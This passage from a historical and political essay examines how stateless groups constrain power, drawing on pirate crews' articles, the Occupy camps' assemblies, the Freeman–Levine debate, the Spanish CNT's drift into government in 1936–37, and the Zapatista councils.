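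The articles also did not protect anyone who had not joined. Low's articles promised mercy to enemies who asked for it, but many crews slaughtered those who resisted, to discourage others. Edward England's men removed him as captain for sparing people who had resisted, so in his case the crew's control over its captain made the ship more dangerous to outsiders. Some of the crew were captives. Low's men seized a young fisherman named Philip Ashton off Nova Scotia in 1722 and threatened to kill him if he would not sign the articles. He refused, and escaped the next year on an island off Honduras.

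The position of Black sailors is harder to judge. The historian Kenneth Kinkor, whose figures Leeson uses, found information on the racial make-up of 23 pirate crews, which were between 13% and 98% Black. Merchant ships also carried Black sailors, but mostly as slaves without pay or a say. Some Black pirates were certainly free. One man in Bartholomew Sharp's crew, whom the commander had freed from slavery, lost a leg in battle, refused an offer of mercy and killed four or five of the enemy before they shot him.

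Leeson argues that self-interest led some crews to treat Black sailors as equals. If 81 men split £8,100 in loot equally, each receives £100. If one of them is a slave and gets nothing, the other 80 receive £101.25 each. For that extra £1.25, each free pirate risks hanging, because the slave has every reason to help the navy find the crew. The owner of a slave on a merchant ship kept all the profit from the slave's labour and did not run this risk.

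This explains why a crew might free a man who would otherwise work beside them for months, but not why they would free people they could sell at the next port. Leeson accepts that pirates often sold captured slaves or kept them for menial work. He cannot say how many of the Black men in Kinkor's figures were free, but he infers that those who carried weapons probably were, since few crews would arm their slaves.

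Roberts's ships show both possibilities. Around a quarter of his crew was Black in 1722. In January of that year, according to Johnson, his men set fire to a slave ship at Whydah in West Africa because its captain would not pay a ransom. About eighty people chained aboard in pairs burned or drowned. When the navy caught up with Roberts a month later, it sold the Black members of his crew into slavery and put the white ones on trial.

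### Rules in the Occupy camps

On 17 September 2011, protesters against the political power of banks and corporations began camping in Zuccotti Park, near Wall Street. Police evicted them on 15 November, but by then people had set up similar camps around the world. The historian Mark Bray interviewed 192 of the main New York organisers. Of these, 39% called themselves anarchists, and about another third held views close to anarchism.

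For *Occupy and the constitution of anarchy*, Kinna, Prichard and Swann (2019) read the minutes of about 140 general assemblies, the open meetings that made decisions in the New York, Oakland and London camps. They argue that, whatever the occupiers called their arrangements, the camps in practice had constitutions, made up of declarations, institutions, rules and ways of deciding. Many occupiers would have disagreed. London's assembly rejected a statement that Glasgow had written because it was "more like a constitution" than people could accept.

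The declarations gave people a shared standard to appeal to. When a group in London wanted to run an Occupy candidate for mayor, opponents pointed to the camp's founding statement, which kept it out of party politics. No judge could enforce the statement. To the extent that it worked, it worked like a written constitution in Weingast's account, by helping people recognise a breach and object to it together.

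Some institutions separated powers in a way Montesquieu would have recognised. In London, volunteer Tranquillity teams dealt with fights and harassment but could only mediate, while the general assembly kept the power to judge and punish. The assembly also capped what groups could spend without asking and considered rotating some of the people who negotiated with St Paul's Cathedral, whose land the camp occupied. If the same few people always negotiated, the church might in effect choose the camp's leaders.

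To stop people appointing themselves as spokesmen, Oakland's assembly decided on 31 October that the camp would disown any public statement that hadn't gone through the assembly. In December, women and people of colour were leaving the London camp after others had ignored or bullied them, and one woman had found a drunk man in her tent. That month the camp adopted ground rules requiring people to be peaceful and sober, and anybody who kept breaking them could lose their membership. Expulsion was the main penalty, though the assembly also discussed calling the police.

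Expulsion from a camp was a mild penalty for people with homes, but homeless people who had come for food and company could lose both.

The camps' decision procedures gave small minorities a good deal of power. All three camps sought consensus, and a participant who thought a proposal violated the camp's basic values could block it. New York and Oakland allowed a large majority, usually 90% or more, to overrule objectors. On 26 October Oakland's assembly voted 1,484 to 36 for a general strike. But a policy of zero tolerance for racism, sexism and violence failed there that month because only 63% supported it.

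The supermajority rule mattered most on 4 December, when some members proposed renaming the camp Decolonize Oakland. They argued that "occupy" was an ugly word to use on land taken from the Chochenyo Ohlone people. The vote was 198 to 91, with 19 abstentions. With 198 votes in favor, the proposal could pass the 90% threshold only if no more than 22 people voted against it, so the name stayed and the movement split. The rule stopped a majority from imposing its will, but it also let about a third of the meeting keep a name that most people there had voted to drop.

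Kinna and colleagues call this way of deciding "deeply conservative, for better and worse". Bray defended it, telling them that without it newcomers would probably have voted out the camps' anarchist practices. The method was meant to prevent anyone from ruling, but it protected the founders' preferences from people who arrived later, as the amendment procedure in a national constitution does.

Kinna and Prichard (2026), in *Constitutionalising Anarchy*, extend the argument from the camps to a century of unions, protest movements and cooperatives. They hold that anarchists adopted the republican concern with dividing and balancing power but detached it from the state and private property. They discuss thinkers from Proudhon to the American labour organiser Lucy Parsons and the Japanese journalist Kotoku Shusui. Smith (2025), in *The Coming Anarchy*, reports that they define anarchy as politics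 that rejects any final or fixed point of authority.

This demands more than having no police. An assembly, its committees and its founding principles should all be able to challenge each other, with none having the last word. Oakland came close to that and ended up with a dispute nobody could settle. London, by contrast, regularly described its assembly as sovereign. Kinna and Prichard can argue that a split is better than forced unity, and it probably was for people who could start another group, but residents of a town who share a reservoir would find it harder to separate.

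### Freeman, Levine and the elite of friends

Forty years before Occupy, the American feminist Jo Freeman explained why a group without leaders might still have rulers. She first gave *The Tyranny of Structurelessness* as a talk in 1970, when the women's liberation movement consisted largely of small discussion groups that had no officers on principle. Freeman argued that every group that lasts has a structure, and that if nobody writes it down, only those who know the rules can use it.

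She used "elite" to mean a small number of people with power over a larger group that cannot hold them responsible and may not know about their power. These people are usually friends, and seldom conspirators. They talk outside the meetings, so they arrive having already discussed the questions and trusting each other's judgment. Others may speak, but the friends listen mainly to each other. Journalists make matters worse by choosing spokeswomen when the movement will not. The members never appointed these "stars", so they cannot remove them.

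Freeman's remedies resemble the pirates' articles more than a state. Freeman recommends that a group give particular people particular tasks, keep them answerable to everyone, spread authority widely, and rotate jobs slowly enough for people to learn to do them well. The group should also share information, and nobody should have private control over something it needs, such as a printing press or a darkroom that belongs to one member's husband.

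Cathy Levine, an anarchist feminist, replied later in the 1970s with *The Tyranny of Tyranny*. She thought Freeman was asking women to copy the organisations of the male left, which wore people out and treated their personal lives as a distraction. She saw small groups of friends as the movement's great achievement. When members trust one another, she argued, an aggressive woman and a silent one can face what is happening between them, which creating formal offices does not change. Levine wanted such groups to multiply and cooperate without a central organisation.

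Levine and Freeman disagree less about small groups of friends than about what should happen when several such groups have to spend money together. In Levine's groups, as in a forager camp, people who know each other well restrain one another by talking. Freeman worries about meetings where a few people have known each other for years and everyone else is new.

That is a fair description of New York in September 2011. Kinna and colleagues doubt that the camps lasted long enough to test the sociologist Robert Michels's 1911 claim that every organisation ends up under the control of a few. Two months is too short to watch officials entrench themselves. But Freeman's elites need no time to develop, because they form from friendships that already exist when the group begins.

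### Who ran Zuccotti Park?

Hammond (2015), in *The Anarchism of Occupy Wall Street*, reports that the first New York assembly formed a "process group" of people who had long experience of such meetings, many from earlier protests against corporate globalisation, or who had trained with people who did. The group introduced consensus instead of majority voting. One organiser told him that they wanted to create anarchist practices "and popularize them". The group had an agenda and a knowledge of the method that newcomers lacked. Bray identified 192 main organisers of the leaderless movement, which also suggests that some participants had more influence than others.

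The organisers tried to keep their skills from becoming a source of power. Meetings often began with a reminder that facilitators, the people who chaired them, were not leaders and that anyone could take the role. The organisers explained the hand signals and the block each time. An occupier who came every evening could learn to run an assembly within a week or two, but formal equality did not help someone whose children or night shift kept them from coming that often.

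Money put more strain on the arrangement. By late October the camp had received about half a million dollars, which a finance group managed, though the assembly had to approve larger payments. The assembly gave $20,000 to Occupy Oakland, and the money went into an account at Wells Fargo, one of the largest banks in the country. Pulse, a group of drummers who played in the park for hours a day, also fell out with the rest of the camp. Neighbours and other campers wanted less noise, and the assembly restricted the drumming. *New York* magazine reported that the drummers asked for $8,000 to replace damaged instruments and did not get it. One of them compared the people in charge of the donations to the banks they had all come to protest against.

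His complaint is weak evidence of a hidden elite. The drummers had put their case to an open meeting and lost, and any group that shares money has to refuse some requests. But the meeting relied on a few people who understood the accounts, and they could frame the choices. Freeman would have told the group to publish its accounts and rotate the job of managing them. New York did issue financial reports, but it was harder to rotate a job that required someone who could read a balance sheet.

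The largest dispute about power concerned the spokes council. By late October the camp had nearly 70 official working groups and caucuses, and a nightly assembly of hundreds could not coordinate them. Organisers proposed that each group send a regularly rotated "spoke" to sit in an inner circle, with the rest of the group behind to advise. Such a spoke is close to the mandated delegate of anarchist theory. The council would handle logistics and spending, leaving the larger political questions to the assembly.

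Supporters said the plan would decentralise power. On 28 October, others feared that the council would take power away from the assembly, and in one sense they were right, since the assembly was giving up much of its control over the budget. Anyone who turned up could vote in the assembly, but only members of recognised groups had a say in the council, so the council favoured people who already had a job in the camp over people who only slept there.

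Freeman's argument still supports the proposal. Before the council existed, people were already coordinating 70 groups, mostly in private conversations and side meetings. The council let others see who was doing that work and made the delegates replaceable. The assembly accepted the plan after a long argument. Two weeks later, Oakland's occupiers proposed a copy of it, a few days before police raids ended their first camp.

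New York's council came too late to show much, since it had barely begun to meet when the police cleared the park. The council and the assembly carried on over the winter in rented and borrowed rooms, with fewer people and worse quarrels, and by the spring of 2012 neither was working. Eviction was the main reason, but consensus was also hard to sustain once participants no longer shared a kitchen and had little left to decide except how to spend the remaining money.

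The evidence from New York shows that an informal elite formed at the start. There is much less evidence that it dominated anyone. Its members were often outvoted, and dissatisfied campers lost little by leaving. Most people also had little at stake because they did not depend on the camp for a living.

The harder cases involved things that only one or two people could control. In London, the camp at St Paul's quarrelled with a sister occupation over who had the passwords to the website and social media accounts. An assembly could not take control of those accounts by voting. A similar dispute in New York continued for years after the camp ended. In 2014 several former occupiers accused another, Justin Wedes, of locking them out of a Twitter account with more than 150,000 followers. They had no assembly left to appeal to, so they sued him in a New York state court.

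## The Spanish anarchist union federation, 1936–1937

Unlike pirate crews and Occupy camps, the Confederación Nacional del Trabajo (CNT), a Spanish union federation with anarchist aims, could not leave farming, industry and national defence to other people. In July 1936 its members helped to defeat an army revolt in Barcelona and became the strongest armed force in the city. They had spent a generation holding assemblies and binding delegates to their decisions. But within four months four anarchists were ministers in the Spanish government, although the CNT existed to abolish the state and few of its members had any say in the decision to join.

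### Limited contracts and bound delegates

The theory goes back to 1863, when Proudhon, in *The Federative Principle and the Need to Reconstitute the Party of Revolution*, described federation as a contract in which families, towns or provinces take on equal obligations to one another for one or more specific tasks. The federation's officers are responsible for those tasks alone. The essential point, in the passage *Proudhon Federation* reproduces, is that the parties keep "more rights, more liberty, more authority, more property than they abandon."

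Suppose that three towns agree to maintain a road, and they appoint officers and give them money for gravel and labour. The officers cannot open a school or raise a militia, because nobody gave them that power, and each town keeps its own funds and armed men. If a fourth town joins, the officers have a longer road to maintain but no new kind of power. A state, by contrast, gains taxpayers and soldiers with every province it adds. The American Constitution also lists the powers of the central government, but those include taxing citizens directly and keeping an army, so the central government can become more powerful than the states.

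These ideas reached Spain early. According to Kinna and Prichard, the Catalan politician Francesc Pi i Margall translated two of Proudhon's works and later became president of Spain's short-lived First Republic.

A federation that limits the centre's tasks must still decide who represents its member groups. An elected deputy who may vote as he likes for several years can easily come to share the interests of the other deputies. In a programme he wrote in 1868, Bakunin proposed that barricades and districts send delegates who were bound by instructions and could be recalled. Each delegate reports back after a meeting, so his group can find out whether he followed its instructions. Delegates can compare instructions and find common ground, but they have to take any new proposal back to their groups.

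This takes time, which is usually short in a revolution. Bakunin also wanted a small secret brotherhood to guide the revolution, and no assembly could have recalled its members.

### The CNT before the war

Baker's *Anarchist Counter Culture in Spain* reports that the CNT had 982 union sections and 550,595 members in May 1936, and calls it the largest union of its kind in history. All the workers in one industry in a town usually belonged to the same union. The unions of a city formed a local federation, and the local federations formed regional ones. Between national congresses, delegates met in smaller gatherings called plenums.

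According to Evans's *The Conscience of the Spanish Revolution* (2016), which draws on the minutes of anarchist meetings, the CNT had no permanent national leadership. Each congress chose a region, whose committee served temporarily as the National Committee and was supposed only to coordinate. The writer Gerald Brenan, who lived in Spain for years, reported that the whole organisation had a single paid secretary. Most officers therefore worked beside the people who had elected them and had no union salary to lose. The government had banned the CNT for much of the 1920s, so its branches were used to acting without instructions from above.

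The system seemed to be working in May 1936. Members met on successive Sundays to debate the agenda of a congress in Zaragoza, which 649 delegates attended. The congress approved a sketch of a future society with economic equality, decisions by assembly and an armed population. But it did not debate how to respond to the military coup that nearly everybody expected. The body that coordinated the CNT's armed defence committees seems to have discussed its plans in private.

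Secrecy was sensible because the police would have read any public plan, but it also meant that no union had told its delegates what to do if they beat the army. Armed action had already escaped the members' control once. The Iberian Anarchist Federation (FAI), a network of small groups founded in 1927, aimed to keep the CNT revolutionary. In Barcelona, a handful of friends who called themselves Nosotros ("We") effectively made up the Catalan defence committee. In January 1933 they launched an uprising on their own initiative, which went beyond the power to frame a meeting's choices that Freeman attributed to elites of friends. The uprising failed within days, and police killed 22 people in the Andalusian village of Casas Viejas.

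### Barcelona, July 1936

Army officers rose against the Republic on 17 July. In Barcelona about 2,000 members of the defence committees fought them alongside loyal police and crowds of workers, and the last rebel barracks fell on 20 July. That day five men from the CNT and the FAI went to see Lluís Companys, president of the Generalitat, the Catalan regional government. Yeoman (2019), in *The Spanish Civil War*, quotes him telling them that they were "masters of the city and of Catalonia". They discussed forming a joint committee of all the anti-fascist organisations to run the war and keep order.

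The CNT's regional committee accepted by telephone, on condition that a plenum approve the decision the next day. By the time the plenum met, the Central Committee of Anti-Fascist Militias was already at work. Fidel Miró, a leader of the anarchist youth movement, remembered the meeting as a gathering of "committees and notable activists" rather than a proper plenum. Unions had barely had time to elect delegates, let alone instruct them.

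Juan García Oliver of the Nosotros group wanted to "go for everything", which meant carrying out the social revolution at once. Federica Montseny, a well-known anarchist writer, said this would be an anarchist dictatorship. Diego Abad de Santillán of the FAI warned that foreign powers would intervene. Others proposed cooperating for the time being and strengthening the CNT's position first. Only José Xena, who represented the industrial district of Baix Llobregat, voted against joining the committee. García Oliver had argued against it too, but he then took a seat on it.

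The members had not mandated this. The closest they had come to an instruction was the Zaragoza programme, which the meeting postponed. But they had not mandated the alternative either, the plan to go for everything, which would have begun with the orders of a few armed men. Ricardo Sanz, another member of Nosotros, later said that the organisation opposed dictatorship and "that's what it would have been if our position had been accepted". A republican would have had good reason to fear García Oliver's victory, and so would many workers who were not anarchists.

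The mandate failed because the committees made an agreement first and then asked a hurried meeting to approve it. Public scrutiny did not make up for this. Diego Camacho, then a young activist and later a historian under the name Abel Paz, recalled that most members either did not know about the militia committee or thought it was just another revolutionary committee.

The anarchists accepted five of the committee's fifteen seats. Each organisation named its own representatives, so no assembly could remove the other ten. Legally, the committee answered to the Generalitat, which the anarchists had left in place with its president, officials and right to issue decrees.

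### Into two governments

At the end of August the CNT's Catalan leaders decided to join the Generalitat, the regional government. The historian César Lorenzo says a secret regional plenum made the decision, though the circumstances are unclear. Ordinary members heard about it a month later, when their leaders were already negotiating over posts. The CNT entered the government on 26 September with three councillors, who faced a bloc of seven determined to restore normal government. The militia committee dissolved on 1 October.

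The national decision took longer. Only three regions sent delegates to a plenum in Madrid on 4 August. A second plenum, on 3 September, agreed in principle to take part in government, but not yet. A third, on 15 September, proposed a national defence council in which the CNT and the socialist union, the UGT, would have five seats each and moderate republicans four. The prime minister, the socialist Francisco Largo Caballero, rejected this. A plenum on 18 October dropped the demand and agreed to join the government, and on 4 November Montseny became minister of health and García Oliver minister of justice. Two other CNT members took industry and trade. The four served with fourteen ministers from other parties.

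Regional delegates had at least voted for this, which makes it harder to call the entry into government a plot by four people. But there was no new congress, and Evans (2023), in *The Spanish Anarchist Movement (1871–1939)*, says the leaders consulted the wider membership little and sometimes not at all. He concludes in his thesis that nobody can say for certain whether most members agreed.

At the September plenum the national secretary, Horacio Martínez Prieto, had also persuaded delegates to change the National Committee from a temporary duty that one region performed for the rest into a permanent body of regional representatives. The committee could now make policy, which gave the union a centre whose business was not limited to a few agreed tasks. Proudhon's contract was supposed to rule this out. Prieto later said he had committed the CNT to turning its militias into regular army units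 "on the sly".

Criticism in the press also became a weaker restraint. The CNT's Catalan leaders removed the editor of its main newspaper, *Solidaridad Obrera*, after he published an article against putting the militias under army discipline. Under temporary editors, the paper then printed the claim that state and government would "oppress the people still less" with anarchists inside them. Local anarchist papers in Valencia and Lleida still attacked the decision, but critics could no longer use the paper with the widest reach.

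The membership had changed too. A Catalan decree of August 1936 made union membership compulsory, and the CNT's reported strength in the region rose from at most 175,000 to around a million. Many of the newcomers had joined to get work or protection. The experienced members who knew how to question a committee had gone to the front or into official jobs. When an international anarchist body rebuked Nemesio Galve, the CNT's delegate to it, for also working for the Generalitat, he replied that if the CNT forbade holding both kinds of post, it would have no activists of any standing left.

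Recall did work once. As Franco's troops approached Madrid in November, the government voted to move to Valencia. The anarchist ministers resisted for two days and then consented. Anarchists at roadblocks stopped some of the fleeing ministers, and Prieto lost his post over the scandal. His successor, Mariano Rodríguez Vázquez, was just as committed to staying in the government. Members could remove an unpopular secretary, but the war, the alliance and the official posts remained, so the next secretary faced the same pressures.

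### May 1937

By the spring of 1937, bread queues were long in Barcelona and the Generalitat was trying to disarm civilians. On 3 May its police tried to seize the telephone exchange, which the CNT had held since July 1936. About 7,000 anarchists took up arms, workers went on strike, and by the next day barricades had cut off the government forces in the city centre.

Evans shows that the neighbourhood defence committees coordinated the fighting, so it was not a spontaneous riot. A key organiser was Julián Merino, a transport workers' leader and secretary of the city's anarchist groups. In April, a meeting of those groups, the defence committees and the anarchist youth had mandated a mobilisation against the state. The people on the barricades therefore had firmer authority under the movement's own rules than the leaders who told them to go home. But only one city had given the mandate, and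 fighting behind the front put the whole Republic at risk. Proudhon's principle that the parts keep most of the power offers little help when one part uses its power in ways that may ruin the others.

García Oliver flew in from Valencia and broadcast an appeal for calm, saying everyone fighting was his brother. Some admirers assumed his captors had forced him to say it. On the morning of 5 May the delegate of the regional defence committee told the leaders, "We can't hold back the neighbourhoods any longer." The committees had a plan to attack the Generalitat, the police station and the Communist headquarters, with support from the guns on Montjuïc, the hill above the port.

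The leaders responded by adding four people to the defence committee. Among them were a councillor in the Generalitat; José Manzana, an officer who had overseen the conversion of an anarchist militia into an army unit; and Xena, who had cast the only vote against collaboration in July. The attack never took place. Evans thinks the new members probably helped to call it off, though no minutes prove it. One of the new members had brought a resolution from soldiers at the front offering to march on Barcelona, and the meeting rejected it, apparently without discussion.

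Thousands of police arrived from Valencia and the barricades came down. Estimates of the dead range from about two hundred to five hundred. The bodies of twelve young anarchists who had been tortured to death were found in a cemetery outside the city. Communist gunmen almost certainly killed the Italian anarchist Camillo Berneri, who had warned for months that the CNT's committees were taking power from its members. In June the authorities arrested the leaders of the POUM, a small dissident Communist party that had fought beside the anarchists, and Soviet agents murdered its best-known figure, Andreu Nin.

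At a meeting on 8 May, the leaders insisted that the defence committees hand over their prisoners, although the government was still holding CNT members. An exasperated delegate answered that agreements "must be approved beforehand in consultation with the comrades" for anyone to obey them. Manzana admitted that the movement had spent twenty years teaching the masses to disobey and could hardly demand discipline from them overnight.

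The plainest breach of a mandate came two months later, inside the FAI. Its national committee wanted to register the federation as a legal organisation and replace its small groups with large local branches that any anarchist could join. The Catalan groups voted 43 to 27 against legalisation. Their delegates then signed the plan anyway at a national meeting in Valencia, citing the meeting's unanimity and adding that their region would have the final word. The Aragonese delegates did the same. The plan did not in fact have unanimous support, since the two regions that had voted against had 775 groups and the three in favour had 615. Catalan groups kept objecting, but a meeting in August that no Catalan delegate attended declared the plan unanimous and went ahead.

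The military threat could not excuse this, because the CNT had already lost its ministries in the national government and the question was an internal one that could have waited for a congress.

### Factories and farms under workers' assemblies

Assemblies had more success at the bottom of the movement. Workers took over about 3,000 businesses in Barcelona in the first months of the war, including the city's transport and public services. Many of these businesses raised the lowest wages or paid everyone the same. Yeoman quotes a textile worker who said everyone "felt themselves in charge now". Some industries merged small workshops into larger plants, bought new machines and matched or beat their pre-war output, despite shortages of raw materials and lost markets.

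These firms show that elected committees could run a modern industrial city without owners, at least for a while. The firms were less successful at sharing with each other. A factory with new machines and a full warehouse could pay good wages, while one with neither could barely pay any, and members of the CNT complained that workers were behaving like joint capitalists. A campaign in early 1937 tried to bring whole industries, and then housing and food distribution, under union control. The Generalitat had already moved toward state control with its decree of October 1936, which recognised the takeovers but gave the government a representative inside each large collectivised firm.

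Union officials also complained of absenteeism and indifference among the new members, and introduced rules much like an employer's. In December 1937 the CNT's representatives told an international congress in Paris, "We cannot allow workers to determine for themselves the mode of their salary."

In eastern Aragon, villages pooled land, tools and animals. A village assembly typically elected a committee, and work teams chose delegates who met to plan the next day's jobs. Many villages abolished money and issued coupons or rations according to family size. A regional federation that met at Caspe in February 1937 counted about 275 collectives with roughly 140,000 members.

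The main dispute about the Aragonese collectives is how many of their members joined willingly. Most villages lay behind militia columns from Barcelona, and some columns shot local opponents before any vote took place. Ronald Fraser, who interviewed hundreds of survivors for *Blood of Spain* (1979), concluded that a revolutionary minority had carried out collectivisation under the general cover of the militias. But some villages with strong CNT branches and a history of conflict over land had begun collectivising before the columns arrived. Yeoman thinks there is no simple answer, and notes that collectivisation was popular with labourers and poorer peasants.

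Many collectives allowed a family to stay out and farm as much land as it could work without hired hands. This was a real choice where the family could still buy and sell. But where the collective ran the only shop and mill, and armed militiamen regarded anyone who stayed out as a fascist, a peasant had good reason to join even if no one threatened him. By the standards of republican theory, the militia dominated him.

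In August 1937 the central government sent the army into Aragon, which provided a rough test of whether peasants had joined the collectives willingly. Troops under a Communist commander broke up collectives, returned land to its former owners and arrested hundreds of people. Some peasants gladly left at once. Others refused to work under the old arrangements, and José Silva, a Communist official in charge of land reform, later admitted that the attack had disrupted farming so badly that much of the land was unprepared at sowing time. Many collectives formed again, usually smaller, which suggests that some members had been willing and others had not.

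Equality also had limits inside the collectives, many of which set lower wages for women than for men. Mujeres Libres ("Free Women"), an anarchist organisation with about 20,000 members, ran classes and campaigned for equal pay, but the CNT and the FAI never gave it equal standing. Women had fought on the barricades in July 1936, and recruiting posters showed them carrying rifles. By the autumn the Republic was removing them from the front line, and Evans finds that the CNT's leaders helped enforce this.

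### The patrols

The militia committee in Barcelona set up a police force, the Control Patrols, in August 1936. Roughly half of its 700 or so members belonged to the CNT and the rest to other parties. Its chiefs were a socialist and Aurelio Fernández of the Nosotros group. The patrols searched houses and arrested suspected supporters of the revolt, and many of the people they took away never came back.

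The historians Josep Maria Solé i Sabaté and Joan Villarroya counted more than 8,000 killings behind the lines in Catalonia during the war, most of them in 1936. The victims included landowners, employers, right-wing activists and many priests and monks. It is unknown how many of these people the patrols killed, because freelance gangs, village committees and members of other parties also carried out killings. But anarchists had more armed men in Catalonia than any other group. In October 1936 the Marist order of teaching brothers paid 200,000 francs for permission to leave for France. The patrols took the money, seized the brothers and shot more than forty of them.

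Franco's side killed far more people across Spain, on orders from above, but that does not support the anarchist claim that people without a state can restrain their own power-seekers. A union member could vote against a committee, but a priest had no vote, no delegate and no court that the patrols would obey. Binding mandates protected the members who gave them, much as the pirates' articles protected those who signed.

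Some anarchists objected to the killings. Joan Peiró, a glassworker who later became minister of industry, denounced the killers in his local newspaper, though he also thought bloodshed natural in a revolution. The CNT could be as lawless as its own offenders when it dealt with them. In January 1937, a meeting of the metalworkers' union sentenced Luciano Ruano, a former militia commander, to death for robbery and murder in the Aragonese countryside. He remained free until July, when gunmen shot him, apparently with the consent of the regional leadership. The gunmen also killed his girlfriend, his brother and his brother's girlfriend.

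Killings fell sharply from the end of 1936, as ordinary courts and police took over from the committees. This is strong evidence for the republican view that people need a common authority to protect them from armed neighbours. That authority then imprisoned anarchists and members of the POUM, and it failed to protect Nin from agents of the Soviet Union, its main arms supplier.

### Why the federation gave way

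Vernon Richards, an English anarchist, put most of the blame on the leaders in *Lessons of the Spanish Revolution* (1953). He thought they were wrong to treat an anarchist dictatorship and a share in government as the only options, because the unions could have rejected both and gone on running the factories and militias they already controlled. In his view, a few prominent people instead decided for everyone, and holding office corrupted them, as anarchists had always said it would corrupt anyone.

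Richards is right about the procedure. Leaders chose to stay silent for a month about joining the Generalitat and to break the mandate in Valencia, and more honest leaders could have chosen differently. But the careers of the people involved do not look much like betrayal. García Oliver had argued for revolution in July 1936, and Xena had voted for it. By December 1937 Xena was telling the Paris congress that the CNT could have had its way only by killing its allies. Evans calls such people "neither traitors to their anarchist ideals nor entirely consistent", and finds that, in general, the nearer activists were to the state, the less radical they became. Even Montseny and Martínez Prieto, who scorned procedure, needed delegates who would vote for them.

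The Friends of Durruti, a group formed in March 1937, thought the real problem was the lack of a plan. The group was named after Buenaventura Durruti, an anarchist commander who had died at Madrid, and many of its members had left the front when the militias became regular units. During the May fighting it called for a revolutionary council to replace the Generalitat. In a 1938 pamphlet, the group called the CNT "utterly devoid of revolutionary theory" and proposed that such a council run the war, public order and foreign relations while the unions ran the economy. Workers would elect the council's members, who would hold office for limited periods under the control of the union assemblies.

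A Marxist version of this argument, in International Socialist Review, is that anarchists who rejected every kind of state power had no way to replace the old state and so ended up cooperating with it. This fits the paralysis of July, when the victors could think of only two options and disliked both. But the Russian revolutionaries had a theory of state power, and their factory committees and elected soviets still lost control to the party within a few years. In both countries, according to Evans, organisations took over administrative work during a civil war, sent their best activists to do it, and then had to discipline the members left behind.

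The CNT did have a plan. Evans and Stainforth, in *Learning to Live*, take seriously the descriptions of the future society that members debated before and during the Zaragoza congress. Those proposals said a good deal about communes and assemblies but included no rule for an emergency. They did not say who could make agreements with other parties when there was no time to consult, how soon such an agreement would lapse without a vote, or who would command the armed men. The Friends of Durruti supplied part of the answer, but many anarchists took the word "council" to mean another dictatorship. When Clara and Paul Thalmann, two foreign sympathisers, handed out the group's leaflet on the barricades, they met with distrust in many places.

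The ministers said they had no choice. Germany and Italy were arming Franco, and Britain and France had agreed to sell arms to neither side. The anarchists were weak or absent in much of the Republic's territory and a minority in Madrid. A CNT that took power in Barcelona would have had to fight Franco while quarrelling with its allies, and might have lost Catalonia's access to money and foreign arms. If it had fallen, its opponents would have blamed anarchism for the fascist victory. According to Camacho, that fear also weighed on the defence committees in May.

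Much of this is true, and it explains why the CNT needed some kind of alliance, but not why the alliance took the form it did. Four ministers out of eighteen could not change policy, and the western democracies did not send arms in return for a more respectable government. A joint committee of the unions, which the CNT had proposed in September, would also have been an alliance. Yeoman describes the radicals' alternative as a minority position that was very unlikely to succeed, but thinks its existence weakens the claim that the leaders had no other option.

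Alexander Schapiro, a veteran of the Russian revolution and one of the CNT's severest critics, thought the mistake was accepting a conventional war at all. Trench warfare needed officers, conscripts and a war industry, and these needed something very like a state. Evans agrees that it became hard to keep the fighting linked to the social revolution once the front settled into trenches. No one has shown how a looser kind of war would have beaten Franco's professional troops, who had German and Italian aircraft.

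The opposition never left the CNT, although leaving is the check on which anarchists place most weight. Critics published underground papers and kept up their own networks, but Evans finds that they did not seriously consider a formal break. The organisation supplied their jobs, their weapons and much of their social life, and a split would have left them to face both Franco and the police alone. Merino, who had helped organise the May rising, attacked the leaders for the rest of 1937, but in April 1938 he joined a new executive committee that García Oliver had proposed for the whole movement.

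## The Zapatista communities and north-east Syria: self-government beside an army

The Zapatistas of Chiapas, in southern Mexico, have had more than thirty years to work out how assemblies can control their own armed men, while Spain's anarchists had only ten months, from July 1936 to May 1937. The Zapatista Army of National Liberation (EZLN) began in 1983, when a few urban revolutionaries went to live among Maya farmers in the jungle. On 1 January 1994 it seized several towns. The government sent in troops, then declared a ceasefire after twelve days, following large protests in Mexico City. The rebels returned to the countryside, where their supporters occupied thousands of hectares of ranchers' land and began to govern it. The Zapatistas do not call themselves anarchists, but their rule that officials must "command by obeying" is close to the anarchist idea of the mandated delegate.

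### Unpaid office in fortnightly shifts

The village assembly settles local matters and chooses the people who carry out its decisions. In December 1994 the movement grouped its villages into about thirty autonomous municipalities, each with a council. Subcomandante Marcos, the EZLN's spokesman, later conceded in El Kilombo Intergaláctico's *Beyond Resistance* that these were "still very dependent on the military structure". In August 2003 the Zapatistas added five councils of good government, each responsible for several municipalities. A 2014 estimate put the population under these bodies at 250,000, about a fifth of the indigenous people of Chiapas.

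The sociologist Estrada Saavedra, in *¿Autonomía o hegemonía?*, describes the council at La Realidad, which he visited in its second year. Four municipalities sent two members each. Four of the eight governed while the others farmed at home, and they swapped every fortnight. Nobody could nominate himself. Villages proposed people who had already served locally. Members served three years without pay, and their villages promised to help with their maize while they were away. One member said that when he got home early he went straight out to cut firewood so his family would not go short.

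A village can also remove an official who disobeys it. In *Reading a Video (Part Two)* (2004), Marcos argued that short shifts make bribery harder, because somebody who bribes one team has to start again with the next, and after the next elections with a whole new set of people. He added that officials find it harder to hide behind the complexity of government when half their neighbours have done the job. Freeman had advised feminist groups to rotate tasks slowly enough for people to learn them. The Zapatistas did not follow that advice, and aid workers complained that they reached an agreement with one team and met a different one a week later.

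Rotation brought few women onto the councils. Marcos reported that women held less than 1% of the posts on the elected civilian councils (municipal and good-government), against 33 to 40% on the political committees of the EZLN, a secretive armed organisation. Council work required travel, and neighbours thought badly of a woman who travelled without her husband or children.

### Stolen horses and a demolished house

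Marcos also published a week of entries from the councils' logs, in *Reading a Video (Part Seven)* (2004). In one, non-Zapatista members of a political party in the town of Ocosingo told the council at La Garrucha that thieves had taken nine horses, four saddles and a chainsaw. The council passed the case to the autonomous municipality where the animals seemed to be. Its authorities found the animals, returned them to their owners without accepting payment, and warned the thieves that next time they could go to jail. The council had settled 16 of the 21 cases in the log.

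Outsiders brought such cases because the state's prosecutors were slow or uninterested and the Zapatistas charged no fees. The courts often sentenced offenders to work for the community. The Chiapas Support Committee's *Zapatista autonomous justice* (2016), a review of a book by the researcher Paulina Fernández, also remarks on how surprisingly many non-Zapatistas used these courts.

A land dispute in the same log went less smoothly. A woman named Tránsita had bought a plot from a man who did not own it. Zapatista supporters and other residents knocked down her house, and she filed four criminal complaints with the state. The council proposed returning the land and building materials to her if she withdrew the complaints. She received her things and withdrew three, but kept the one against a local official, who wasn't a Zapatista and had been speaking ill of her. Her bargaining power came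 from the state's prosecutors, without whom she would have been asking the council to rule against its own supporters.

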